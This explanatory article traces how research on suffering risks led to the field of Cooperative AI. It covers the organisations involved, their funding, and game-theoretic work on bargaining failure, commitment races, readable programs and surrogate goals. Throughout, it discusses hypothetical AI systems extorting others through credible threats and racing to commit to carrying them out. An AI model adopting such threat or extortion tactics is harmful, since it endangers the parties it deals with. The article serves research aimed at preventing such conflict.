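# Cooperative AI: from suffering-risk research to a funded field

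## What are suffering risks, and what is Cooperative AI?

Cooperative AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research concerned with how AI systems, and the people and institutions behind them, can reach outcomes that are better for everyone involved when their interests partly conflict. The name dates from 2020. Since 2021 the field has had its own charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which pays for research and supports PhD students.

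Two groups helped develop Cooperative AI. One consisted of researchers on multi-agent systems at the AI company DeepMind, together with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford. The other was a small circle of people whose main concern was preventing suffering on a vast scale, and who had come to see conflict between advanced AI systems as a possible cause of it.

### Suffering risk and related terms

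A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of intense suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, gives a similar definition in its entry *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that works on these risks, quotes a shorter version that David Althaus and Lukas Gloor wrote in 2016: "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Suffering could reach this scale because the future may hold vastly more sentient beings than the present. The center argues that cultural, evolutionary and technological forces could give many of them lives full of severe suffering. Some of this suffering could be incidental, a side effect of a large project with another aim, and some could be inflicted intentionally by beings who control a lot of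 resources.

Existential risk is an older and broader idea than s-risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition covers anything that threatens to "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth. Extinction is the obvious case. An s-risk also counts, but either can happen without the other. LessWrong gives examples involving an AI system with the wrong goals. Such a system might wipe out humanity without causing astronomical suffering. It might instead keep humans as pets, which would limit our future without causing immense suffering, or fill the universe with experiences of severe pain. Someone whose priority is preventing astronomical suffering will sometimes choose different projects from someone whose priority is preventing extinction.

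Most people who work on either problem have some connection to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral priorities today. Longtermists can disagree about what would make the future better, so they may prioritize either the prevention of suffering or the survival of humanity.

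Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) takes the term from Holden Karnofsky, who defined it this way in 2016. Because the definition depends only on AI's effects, a single powerful agent could qualify, and so could a large collection of narrow tools used by people. For Clifton, a catastrophic conflict could therefore be between people whom AI has made much more powerful, as well as between machines acting alone.

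### A mixed-motive situation in numbers

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places strategic situations on a spectrum. At one end, the parties have purely common interests, so whatever is good for one is good for the others. At the other end is pure conflict, as in chess, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In mixed-motive situations, which lie between these extremes, the parties' interests overlap only in part.

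The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which political scientists have long used as a model of arms races. Suppose two states each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to disarm or to arm. With the payoffs that Clifton uses for the game, and with A's payoff first in each cell, the possibilities are these:

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
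| **A arms** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B disarms, A gets −1 by disarming and 0 by arming. If B arms, A gets −3 by disarming and −2 by arming. Arming is one point better for A in both cases, and because the game is symmetric, the same is true for B. Both therefore arm and get −2 each, although they would have got −1 each by both disarming. Mutual arming is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

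The motives are mixed because A and B both prefer (−1, −1) to (−2, −2), but A's favourite outcome, arming while B disarms, is B's worst. The result is also a simple case of what conflict researchers call a bargaining failure, an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement they could have reached.

Talking beforehand does not help much. A promise to disarm is cheap, and breaking it still pays a point. What the two states lack is a credible commitment, a promise or threat that others have reason to believe will be carried out. Suppose they could sign a treaty that takes two points from any state that arms. Arming against a disarmed neighbour would now yield −2 instead of 0, and arming against an armed one would yield −4 instead of −2. Disarming would be the better choice in both cases, and nobody would end up paying the penalty. (The same sort of device can also make a threat believable,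 which is one reason why people who worry about conflict take such an interest in it.)

Researchers can replace the two states with learning programs. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such learners in the same environment, where each one's reward depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing as they learn. In the game above, two simple learners with no memory of earlier rounds would tend to end up arming, because arming brings a higher reward whatever the other program does. Much of the technical work on cooperation is about when learners avoid that result and how to build learners that do.

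Both groups of founders had a use for this method. Dafoe and colleagues wrote as people steeped in deep learning and reinforcement learning. In its plans for 2021, which appear with the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* (2025), the suffering-focused group proposed to "build a field" around bargaining in artificial learners, with multi-agent reinforcement learning as one of its tools.

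### The definition of Cooperative AI

Dafoe and colleagues define Cooperative AI as AI research meant "to help individuals, humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". They wanted a technically precise scope so that the term would not blur into "beneficial AI" or "trustworthy AI". They also distinguished it from AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its human principal intends. Cooperative AI takes the parties' basic preferences as given and studies how they can do well together.

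The authors consider this problem relatively unambiguous for any given situation and set of agents. That is true of the arms race above, where moving from −2 each to −1 each is an improvement for both. The problem is more ambiguous when several agreements would each improve on the status quo but divide the gains differently. Under the definition, the parties should reach one of those agreements, but it doesn't specify which one, and in real bargaining the parties often disagree about that choice.

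### The organisations and their names

Several of the organisations have changed their names, some more than once, and this makes the history harder to follow than it should be.

The Center on Long-Term Risk began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Brian Tomasik, who had been writing essays on reducing suffering since 2006, started a Facebook poll that month to name a new organisation for research on future suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists no expenses for 2013, when volunteers did all the work, and $28,422 for 2014. The institute became a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity.

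The group took its present name on 6 March 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the old name had seemed "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group, and that British law protects the word "institute", which mattered because the staff had just moved to London. The new name also covered the s-risk work of the Effective Altruism Foundation. At the end of 2021 the group's operations moved to an independent British charity, and its former Swiss parent stopped operating in 2025.

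The agenda by Clifton, the Center on Long-Term Risk's new research director, came out in the months around the move. Its page is dated January 2020, but in a post later that year the center gave the publication date as the end of 2019.

The funder started in Switzerland in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, as the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry records. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures. The date of that last change is less certain, but the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry already used the new name in March 2025. The Swiss company data in onlineinfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures* describe a nonprofit association in Basel whose purpose is to improve the quality of life of future generations. CERR was a separate organisation from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one of its grantees, though the two are easy to confuse.

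The Cooperative AI Foundation began in May 2021 with a $15 million commitment from CERR. Dafoe, its best-known founder, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. While there, he wrote *AI Governance* (2018), a broad programme for research on the politics of AI, two years before *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. The foundation no longer relies on one backer for all its work. Its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) announces a partnership with a philanthropy, a company and a British state research agency.

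### Timeline

- **July 2013:** The Foundational Research Institute begins work.
- **August 2018:** Dafoe publishes version 1.0 of his AI governance agenda.
- **2019:** The Center for Emerging Risk Research starts in Switzerland.
- **January 2020:** Clifton publishes his agenda on conflict and transformative AI.
- **March 2020:** The Foundational Research Institute becomes the Center on Long-Term Risk.
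- **December 2020:** Dafoe and colleagues release *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.
- **May 2021:** A commentary in *Nature* announces the Cooperative AI Foundation.
- **September 2021:** CERR commits $3 million to a Cooperative AI laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University.
- **July 2022:** CERR becomes Polaris Ventures.
- **By March 2025:** Polaris Ventures becomes Macroscopic Ventures.
- **June 2026:** The foundation and its partners open a funding call of up to $10 million.

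### What a change of label could mean

A very small group was concerned about astronomical suffering, which sounded strange to most academics. Within a few years, research on the same sort of conflict the group worried about was appearing under the friendlier name of Cooperative AI, with a commentary in *Nature* and $15 million in funding. The timing suggests a simple explanation, that the change of name brought the research legitimacy and money.

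Whether that is true depends on what changed, and "relabeling" can cover a new name, a new rationale or new research content.

The suffering-focused group's renaming as the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020 was mostly a change of name. The group kept working on s-risks, and its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) still gives reducing them as its purpose, but the new name arrived together with a new city, a new research director and a new agenda. "Cooperative AI" is unlikely to have begun as a new name for the group's research, because Dafoe and his co-authors, seven of whom had DeepMind affiliations, coined the term for their own work, though the group could have adopted it later. The cover of the Dafoe paper dates its first draft to August 2019, some months before Clifton's agenda appeared, but it is unclear whether that draft already used the term.

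A new rationale would mean doing the same studies for a different reason. This is easy to imagine because a result about credible commitments is equally valid whether its author hopes to prevent threats of mass suffering or to help self-driving cars merge in traffic. Clifton wrote about preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between transformative AI systems, while Dafoe and colleagues opened with driving and pandemic preparedness. CERR explained its commitment in a statement that the Cooperative AI Foundation published. The statement referred to "the quality of life of future generations" and did not mention suffering. That phrase can cover concern about s-risks, but a reader who had never heard of s-risks would not have learned about them from it.

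New content, unlike a new label, would mean that researchers are now working on different problems. Clifton's list included the credibility of threats, peaceful ways to bargain and the foundations of rational choice. In its 2026 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for testbeds, studies of large networks of agents, tests of the systems that establish agents' identity and reputation, and methods of oversight. Both include commitment, but much of the rest differs. To the extent that the content changed, later funders were paying for something the earlier group had not offered, and the label explains less of their decision.

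Legitimacy and money may also have different explanations. An academic who had never heard of s-risks might well respond to a better name. But the Center on Long-Term Risk, which focuses on suffering, wrote in its review of 2021 that it had helped the field of Cooperative AI grow by advising CERR, a funder. CERR therefore probably knew the older rationale already and didn't need a new label to take the research seriously.

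## Why did a suffering-focused group study conflict between AI systems, and what did it propose?

In 2016, the group that became the Center on Long-Term Risk listed war between machines as one of the ways advanced AI could cause suffering. By the end of 2019, it had a whole research agenda on conflict. The argument for the change was that conflict can give an AI system a reason to cause suffering. A system that is indifferent to people may hurt them by accident, but it has no particular reason to do so deliberately unless it can get something from someone who cares about suffering by threatening to cause it.

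### From accidents to threats

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, sorted bad outcomes by how much control the makers of a superintelligent AI kept over it. Makers with full control could still have bad goals, such as punishing people outside their own religion. Makers with partial control could produce a "near miss", such as an AI that fills the universe with human-like beings in conditions that were meant to be good but turn out to be miserable. If the makers lost control altogether, Gloor expected most of the suffering to be a by-product. An AI expanding through space might run fleets of robot workers, or simulate the evolution of life to learn how common aliens are, even if the workers or simulated animals could suffer. The list ended with warfare between expanding AIs from different parts of the universe, which might meet, fail to compromise and fight over resources.

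Many of Gloor's remedies concerned the design of a single AI. One was a simple backup goal that would take over if the main goal failed a safety check. He found such work promising because avoiding a set of very bad outcomes should be easier than achieving a single very good outcome.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which David Althaus and Gloor wrote, includes a route to suffering that does not depend on indifference. If one side in a conflict is compassionate and the other is not, the other side can threaten to create terrible conditions as a form of extortion. (The current text dates from an edit in August 2019, so the authors may have added this point after 2016.)

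Accidental suffering is a side effect of an AI's project, and there might be none. A threatener, however, chooses a harm for its effect on the target, so a worse harm gives more leverage, and a target who cares more is easier to threaten. If the target gives in, the threatener has no need to carry out the threat. The harm occurs when the target refuses and the threatener goes ahead, perhaps to protect its reputation. The amount of suffering therefore depends on how often bargaining fails, and game theorists had been studying bargaining failures for decades.

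Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argued that people without a special concern for suffering should also want to prevent these risks (s-risks). They cited estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies, so even if only a small fraction of minds were unhappy, their number would be enormous. A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, might accept that suffering in exchange for many more happy lives, but would still rather avoid it. The difficult cases are projects that make s-risks less likely but extinction more likely, or the reverse. Sotala and Gloor recommended looking for work that avoids this trade-off, which people with different values could support. Preventing wars between AI systems is an obvious candidate.

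*Our Mission*, Gloor's older statement of the group's aims, listed game theory among the group's subjects and international cooperation among the areas where it might find useful interventions. It still gave more prominence to safety mechanisms for AI.

When the group introduced Clifton's agenda in December 2019, it named malevolence, accident and conflict as ways s-risks could arise, and judged conflict to be among the most important, tractable and neglected of these. It was most concerned about threats by powerful AI systems, or by people using them, against the things altruists value. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls such intentional harm "agential" and also counts natural processes as a possible source of s-risks.

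The case for the importance of conflict between AI systems rested on the mechanism above and on the Cold War as a precedent for dangerous threats. That is enough to show that the harm could be very large, but it gives little idea of how likely it is. Neglect was easier to establish, since the Center on Long-Term Risk knew of no other organisation with s-risks as its main focus. Tractability was the boldest claim, because it assumes that research done years in advance can affect how future systems bargain. In support, Clifton argued that early engineering choices, such as whether systems can inspect each other, may determine which peaceful strategies are available later. He also wanted case studies of whether formal research had influenced critical decisions in the past, so he did not regard the matter as settled.

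The argument also applies only if there is more than one powerful party, because a single dominant actor would have no rival left to fight. Clifton thought this at first sight favoured a single dominant actor, but noted that the literature on international relations gives a more complicated picture of which distributions of power are safest.

### Does the priority depend on caring most about suffering?

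Rohin Shah raised an early objection in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research that he edited. He thought the agenda made sense for somebody who considers s-risks far worse than all other risks. He saw few plausible routes to suffering on that scale, because an amoral AI would not normally find human suffering useful, and he agreed that conflict and threats were the most plausible. But for people who also give a lot of weight to extinction, he expected other safety research to do more good. An AI that doesn't care about us seemed to him a more likely failure, and one that was easier to work on with technical methods.

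Another contributor to the newsletter replied, in effect, that research on cooperation is useful in many scenarios and under most value systems. Clifton gave a similar answer when a reader asked whether a focus on s-risks leads to different technical goals. He said this focus changes which AI safety topics come first, and that he had tried to choose topics that people with other concerns would also value.

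These replies show that the work is useful to many people, but not that they should prioritize it. A researcher who mainly fears extinction can agree that peaceful bargaining is valuable and still work on something else. Shah later softened his wording and said the agenda might be quite important for strategy research, but he kept his objection.

One reader challenged Shah's premise that there are few routes to s-risks, arguing that if an intergalactic civilization used just 0.01% of its resources for realistic simulations containing suffering, the total could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. This is a fair point about the definition of s-risks, but it doesn't support studying conflict, because the suffering in the example comes from carelessness or entertainment.

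The date of this exchange is relevant to the question of relabeling, because Clifton was already describing the work as valuable to people with other priorities about a year before Dafoe and colleagues published the paper that named the field.

### Why fight when fighting is costly?

Clifton started largely from the work of political scientists who study war. They try to explain why wars happen when the two sides should be able to agree on roughly the outcome they expect and avoid the destruction.

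Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each. A would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. A expects 60 − 20 = 40 from war, and B expects 40 − 20 = 20. Any division that gives A between 40 and 80 is at least as good as war for both, so it isn't obvious why they would ever fight.

One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 80%, while B thinks its own chance is 70%. A now expects 60 from war and B expects 50. Together they want at least 110 from a territory worth 100, so no division will satisfy both. They could try to correct each other's estimates, but a weak side gains by appearing strong, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay analysed a model of this problem in 2011. Clifton reports their result as showing that a settlement has to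 give each side enough to satisfy it even if it is as strong as it could be, which is possible only if war is costly enough.

Sometimes the sides know all the facts and still cannot commit to an agreement. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war today but only a 20% chance next year, because B is growing stronger. War now is worth 40 to A (60 − 20 = 40). Next year it would be worth nothing (20 − 20 = 0), so B could demand almost the whole territory. B would like to promise A a permanent half share, but next year it will have no reason to keep that promise. If A expects this, it may attack now. The political scientist Robert Powell made this inability to commit central to his account of war in *War as a commitment problem* (2006).

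James Fearon, whose 1995 article is the classic source for these explanations, added a third, that the sides may be fighting over something they cannot divide. Powell had an answer to this. If both sides trust a simulator in which A wins 60% of the time, they can let one run of it decide who gets the whole territory. On average A gets 60 and B gets 40, and each avoids the loss of 20 that war would have caused. Clifton therefore considered private information and the inability to commit more plausible causes of war than indivisibility. The entry on *Conflict* in an online AI safety textbook also presents these two as key reasons bargaining fails.

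However, the simulator does not remove the commitment problem. If B loses the draw, it gets 0 by respecting the result but expects 20 from going to war.

AI could make conflict more or less likely. Clifton expected advanced systems to differ from people in their ability to make credible commitments, to modify themselves or build successors, and to model other agents. A system that could show another its inner workings might prove how strong it is and what it will do. But machines lack some of the signals that evolution gave humans, such as visible anger, and a system that nobody can interpret would have trouble convincing others that its claims are true.

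### Different priors and different ideas of fairness

Honesty might not be enough to prevent a war if two agents have different priors, which are their beliefs before they see the evidence. They can share all their data and still disagree about who would win. In the example above, A and B might remain at 80% and 70% even then.

They could negotiate over which prior to use, but that is another bargaining problem and could fail in the same way. They could also ask a third party to estimate the odds from public data, but they would then need to agree on whom to trust. Clifton left this open. He thought a shared prior was an especially doubtful assumption about the costs of war, since each side knows its own costs best.

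Even agents who agree about all the facts may want different agreements. Clifton compared several formal rules for choosing among them. The utilitarian rule picks the highest total. The Nash rule, after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement and picks the highest product. The egalitarian rule makes the smaller gain as large as possible. Here is an invented case in which the three rules disagree:

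| Agreement | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 1 | **13** | 12 | 1 |
| Y | 7 | 4 | 11 | **28** | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |

The utilitarian rule selects X, the Nash rule Y and the egalitarian rule Z. Any of these agreements is better than none, and no party could call another's rule irrational. But if A's designers built it to insist on X and B's designers built it to insist on Z, the machines would reach no agreement and gain nothing.

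Game theorists call this an equilibrium selection problem. Several stable outcomes exist, and the parties get hurt if they aim for different ones. Theory alone is unlikely to settle which rule everyone will use. In experiments Clifton cites, people often reached bargains that matched neither the Nash solution nor the other standard recommendation, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

### Commitment races

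The game of Chicken shows how the ability to commit can make things worse. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10.

Each driver wants to be the one who keeps going. Suppose A throws its steering wheel out of the window where B can see it. B can now swerve for −1 or crash for −10, so B swerves and A gets 1. But B can do the same, and if both throw out their steering wheels at about the same time, they crash.

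Clifton took up Daniel Kokotajlo's idea of a commitment race, in which an AI system, or its operators, might want to commit very early to carrying out threats unless others meet its demands. A system that takes time to think could lose to one that commits sooner, but committing early means knowing little about the other side, including whether it has made a similar commitment.

Clifton wanted to know when transparency between the parties slows a commitment race and when it gives them more reason to enter one. A country under close surveillance will find it hard to build a doomsday device in secret, so its rivals are less likely to make a conflicting commitment by accident. But transparency can also make commitments more effective, since throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only if the other driver can see it.

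He also sketched a safer kind of commitment. Suppose two agents want the same prize, worth 1 to each. An agent could commit to punishing the other only for refusing a particular split, rather than for refusing to give up the whole prize. To judge whether this is attractive, the agents need to estimate what they would get without it. In one equilibrium of Chicken, each driver goes straight 10% of the time, so they crash in 1% of encounters and each gets an average payoff of −0.1. With these numbers, any split of the prize is better for both.

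The agents still have to pick the same split. If one commits to an even division and the other to 70–30 in its own favour, both may carry out their threats. Clifton acknowledged that the plan is brittle and suggested committing to a bargaining procedure with several rounds of offers instead of a single proposal.

### Programs that can read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a more hopeful use of transparency. In his program games, each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. For example, a program can cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defect.

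In the arms race of the previous section, two copies of this program would both disarm, and each player would get −1. If one player switched to a program that always arms, the codes would no longer match, both sides would arm, and the player who switched would get −2. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and disarmament is stable without a treaty or a court to enforce it.

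The rule is strict, though. If two engineers both want to cooperate and one leaves an extra blank line in the file, their programs will defect against each other. Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium, so the players still have to coordinate on the cooperative one.

Clifton raised a more practical difficulty. Suppose two robots each choose by pressing a button, and each has read the other's code and knows that it outputs "cooperate". Neither can be sure that the other's output controls the arm that presses the button. Real AI systems would need a way to verify that it does. Much of the theory also covered only two players who meet once and see each other's complete code.

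Readable code can also make a threat more convincing, because the victim can check that the program will punish anyone who refuses to pay. Clifton warned that research on credible commitment might make threats more likely or more effective, which is a serious worry for a group whose case is based on the danger of threats. He treated the downsides of his own research programme as a subject for study.

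### Learning systems, people and correlated decisions

Much of this theory assumes rational agents with known goals. Real AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and people may still make some decisions for them, so Clifton included both learned behaviour and human decisions in the agenda.

For reinforcement learners, he outlined a method in which the agents first choose a measure of their joint welfare and then look for policies that score well on it. Each agent watches the other for defection, for instance by comparing the other's actions with the agreed policy or checking whether its own rewards are lower than they should be. If it detects a defection, it switches to a punishment policy.

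In an extreme form of punishment, an agent responds to a defection by making the other agent's payoff as low as possible from then on. This can sustain cooperation if each agent can see everything the other does, but otherwise one misread signal could set off permanent punishment. Clifton called this approach "extremely dangerous" and suggested training more forgiving responses.

People do not always follow the standard theory either. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A purely self-interested responder should accept even a tiny share, but people typically reject unfair offers. An AI system trained to imitate people, or trained in competition with other systems, might acquire similar habits. Some experimental evidence also suggests that commitment matters. In a war game run by the political scientist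 Kai Quek, human subjects went to war much more often when they couldn't make enforceable commitments.

The most speculative part of the agenda concerns agents whose decisions are correlated. Douglas Hofstadter imagined sending the same letter to 20 people who cannot communicate with each other. Anyone who replies "C" adds $2 to everybody else's payment, and anyone who replies "D" adds $5 to their own. Each person gets $5 if all reply "D" and 19 × $2 = $38 if all reply "C".

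A participant's reply cannot cause the others to change theirs, so by the usual causal reasoning "D" always earns $5 more. But if all 20 reason in nearly the same way, a participant who chooses "C" has evidence that the others are choosing it too, and some decision theorists consider that a good reason to choose it. Copies of an AI system could be in this position far more often than people are. Clifton suggested that getting such decisions right might matter even more than giving AI the right goals, because so many distant agents might be involved. He also thought the idea needed much more work before anyone could regard it as a serious possibility.

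### A threat, with and without a surrogate goal

Much of the agenda is an attempt to explain how bargaining fails. Surrogate goals are a way to limit the damage when it does. Tobias Baumann proposed them in 2017, and Clifton based his account of them on notes by Caspar Oesterheld.

The basic threat game has two players, Threatener and Target. Threatener demands some resources and can commit to harming something Target values if Target refuses. With Clifton's payoffs, and with Target's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

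| | Threatener threatens | Threatener does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| **Target would give in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target would refuse** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

Target loses 5 by giving in. If it refuses, Target loses 10 and Threatener loses 2, because in the table Threatener has already committed itself to carrying out the threat after a refusal. Without that commitment, Threatener would avoid its own loss by doing nothing, and Target could ignore the threat.

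There are two stable outcomes. Either Threatener makes a threat and Target gives in, or Threatener makes no threat because Target would refuse. But if each side expects the outcome it prefers, Threatener makes its threat, Target refuses, and they get −10 and −2, the worst result for both.

Suppose Threatener thinks there is a 60% chance that Target will give in. It expects 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2 from making a threat, which is better than 0. If the estimate is right, Target can expect 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × (−10) = −7.

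Now Target appoints a representative to deal with threats. The representative behaves as if it also cared about something that means nothing to Target, for example keeping a certain sequence of digits off a certain computer. This is the surrogate goal. Threatener can threaten to write the digits, and the representative will treat this as seriously as a threat against Target's real interests. Carrying out the new threat is slightly cheaper and costs Threatener 1.9 instead of 2. The table gives Target's real payoff first, then the payoff on which the representative acts, then Threatener's:

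| | Threatens real goal | Threatens surrogate goal | Makes no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Representative gives in** | −5, −5, 5 | −5, −5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Representative refuses** | −10, −10, −2 | **0**, −10, −1.9 | 0, 0, 0 |

If the representative gives in, Threatener gets 5 from either threat. If it refuses, Threatener loses 1.9 with the surrogate threat instead of 2. Threatener therefore does at least as well by threatening the surrogate goal, and better whenever there is some chance of a refusal. With the same 60% chance of success, its expected payoff rises from 2.2 to 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1.9 = 2.24.

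Target's expected payoff rises from −7 to −3. Target still loses 5 whenever its representative gives in, so the surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion. It only changes what happens after a refusal, when Threatener writes some meaningless digits on a computer and nobody suffers.

### When would a surrogate goal work?

Threatener has to believe that the representative will act on the surrogate goal. This could be difficult, because outsiders are unlikely to be able to read an advanced AI system's goals directly. A system could demonstrate its goal through its behaviour, but convincingly protecting something worthless takes resources that it could use for its real aims. Clifton suggested that a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a fact without revealing anything else, might let Target prove that the goal exists without disclosing how it would respond to a threat.

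The surrogate goal must also draw threats away from the real one without inviting many new ones. In the original game, making a threat is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 28.6%. With the surrogate goal, the threshold falls to 27.5%. A bigger discount would make the surrogate more tempting to threaten, but it would also make threats worthwhile against more targets.

Another problem is that once the representative cares about the surrogate goal, it may want a second one to protect the first, and then a third to protect the second. If each goal has to be a little easier to threaten than the one before, Target might give away much more than it would have lost with a single surrogate. Also, nobody had worked out how to train a learning system to choose a suitable surrogate goal.

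The hardest condition to meet may be that the representative has to give in about as often as Target would have. Target has a strong incentive to break this condition. Under a real threat, Target loses 5 by giving in and 10 by refusing. Under a surrogate threat, it still loses 5 by giving in but loses nothing by refusing, so once the surrogate goal is in place, Target would like its representative to refuse every time.

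Threatener can work this out too. Suppose it still expects a 60% success rate from real threats but thinks the representative will give in to only 20% of surrogate threats. A surrogate threat is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1.9 = −0.52, while a real one is worth 2.2, so Threatener goes back to real threats. With these payoffs, the surrogate stops working even if its success rate drops only from 60% to just under 59.5%. The exact figure depends on the discount of 0.1, but a small discount leaves Target very little room to become tougher.

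Vojta Kovařík, a researcher on game theory and AI safety, formalized several objections to surrogate goals in 2021. He looked at the larger game around the threat, in which the players can anticipate the surrogate goal and change their policies in response. A surrogate goal that improves one encounter may not improve this larger game. The target has a reason to adopt a surrogate goal and then resist more often, and a threatener who expects this has a reason to commit in advance to ignoring surrogate goals. The two sides could then enter a commitment race over whether surrogate goals count.

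These objections do not rule out surrogate goals, but Target has to commit both to caring about the surrogate and to being no more stubborn than before. Transparent AI systems might be able to prove both commitments, but an operator who can secretly adjust the representative afterwards will have trouble convincing anyone.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalized the idea behind surrogate goals into what they called safe Pareto improvements. In their setting, people have representatives play a game for them and can change the representatives' instructions. The change is safe if each person does at least as well as under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played the original game.

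The threat example meets this standard if the representative's behaviour stays the same. Each outcome of the old game has a counterpart in the new one. Both sides get what they got before when the representative gives in or when there is no threat. When the representative refuses a threat, Target gets 0 instead of −10 and Threatener gets −1.9 instead of −2. No outcome is worse for either side, so the example meets the standard whether the representative refuses 1% or 90% of the time.

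The parties can accept this change even if they disagree about both how likely each outcome is and which equilibrium they should play. A normal peace plan needs them to agree on one or the other, so the change avoids a large part of the earlier difficulty.

The idea also works outside extortion, and both sides can change their instructions together. In the game of Chicken, for example, two principals who send machines to drive for them could agree to replace a real crash, which costs each of them 10, with a harmless penalty of −2 each, while instructing the machines to treat the penalty as if it were −10. The machines would then swerve and drive on as often as before. If each drives on 10% of the time, the principals' average payoff rises from −0.1 to −0.02, and the improvement would be larger for machines that crash more often.

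If the machines learned that the penalty was only −2, they might drive on more often, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The argument holds only if the delegates play the new game the same way as the old one and the principals don't interfere. It also leaves open which improvement the principals should choose. They could set the penalty at −2 each, or at −1 for A and −9 for B, and either would be better for both of them than a real crash. A and B would disagree about which to adopt and would have to bargain over it.

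## Why did the group say less about suffering in public?

In its early years the group stated its ethics openly. On the mission page of the Foundational Research Institute, Gloor wrote that its main ethical focus was to reduce involuntary suffering, and that even a large amount of happiness could not easily outweigh extreme suffering such as torture. By the end of 2021 the group, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, thought that drawing attention to suffering risks might do harm, and it kept much of its research unpublished.

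The group cut back its talk of how bad the future might be overall and its advocacy of suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. It still stated its purpose, reducing s-risks, in each of its annual reviews for 2019, 2020 and 2021.

### From moral advocacy to research

The Effective Altruism Foundation, the group's parent organisation, had campaigned on global health and animal welfare, and its ballot initiative led the city of Zurich to raise its yearly aid budget from $3 million to $8 million. Suffering in the far future was a harder cause to promote, even among longtermists. In its review of 2019, the Center on Long-Term Risk said that, until 2018, longtermists who worried about suffering had rarely collaborated with those who worried about extinction, although their philosophical views overlapped and both groups worked on AI.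 It believed its research had received less attention as a result.

The group spent about four years trying to close this gap. It visited other research organisations and asked longtermists for feedback. In response, it decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on how to reduce s-risks, and it encouraged others with the same concern to do the same. According to the review, the group considered research more pressing anyway, so the feedback may have sped up a decision it was already inclined to make.

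Some of the group's wording in 2019 fit the new approach. It held three workshops on s-risks from AI that year and called two of them, in Berlin and near London, "S-risk research workshop". The third, held near San Francisco with 21 researchers from organisations such as DeepMind and OpenAI, was called "Preventing disvalue from AI". The group also told potential donors that they did not have to accept suffering-focused ethics. They could instead believe that s-risks were fairly likely compared with very good futures, or that work on them was neglected and reasonably tractable.

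### What the two sets of guidelines asked for

The most deliberate step was a pair of documents from 2019 about how longtermists should write. The group drafted the first in March. In the September version, *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) asked people who wanted to reduce suffering in the long-term future to minimize the risk of readers contemplating human extinction as a goal, present their views in a balanced way, promote cooperation and compromise, and put vivid descriptions of suffering in context.

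The group worried mainly about people who combine three things: they expect the future to contain more bad than good, they believe in acting on their own calculation of the consequences even against common-sense morality and the wishes of most other people, and they take such conclusions literally enough to act on them. Such people might try to obstruct work to prevent extinction, or turn to violence. The group already argued against acting alone in this way, and it did not want to discourage people from taking ideas seriously, which it saw as central to effective altruism. But it could stop spreading the belief that the future will be bad.

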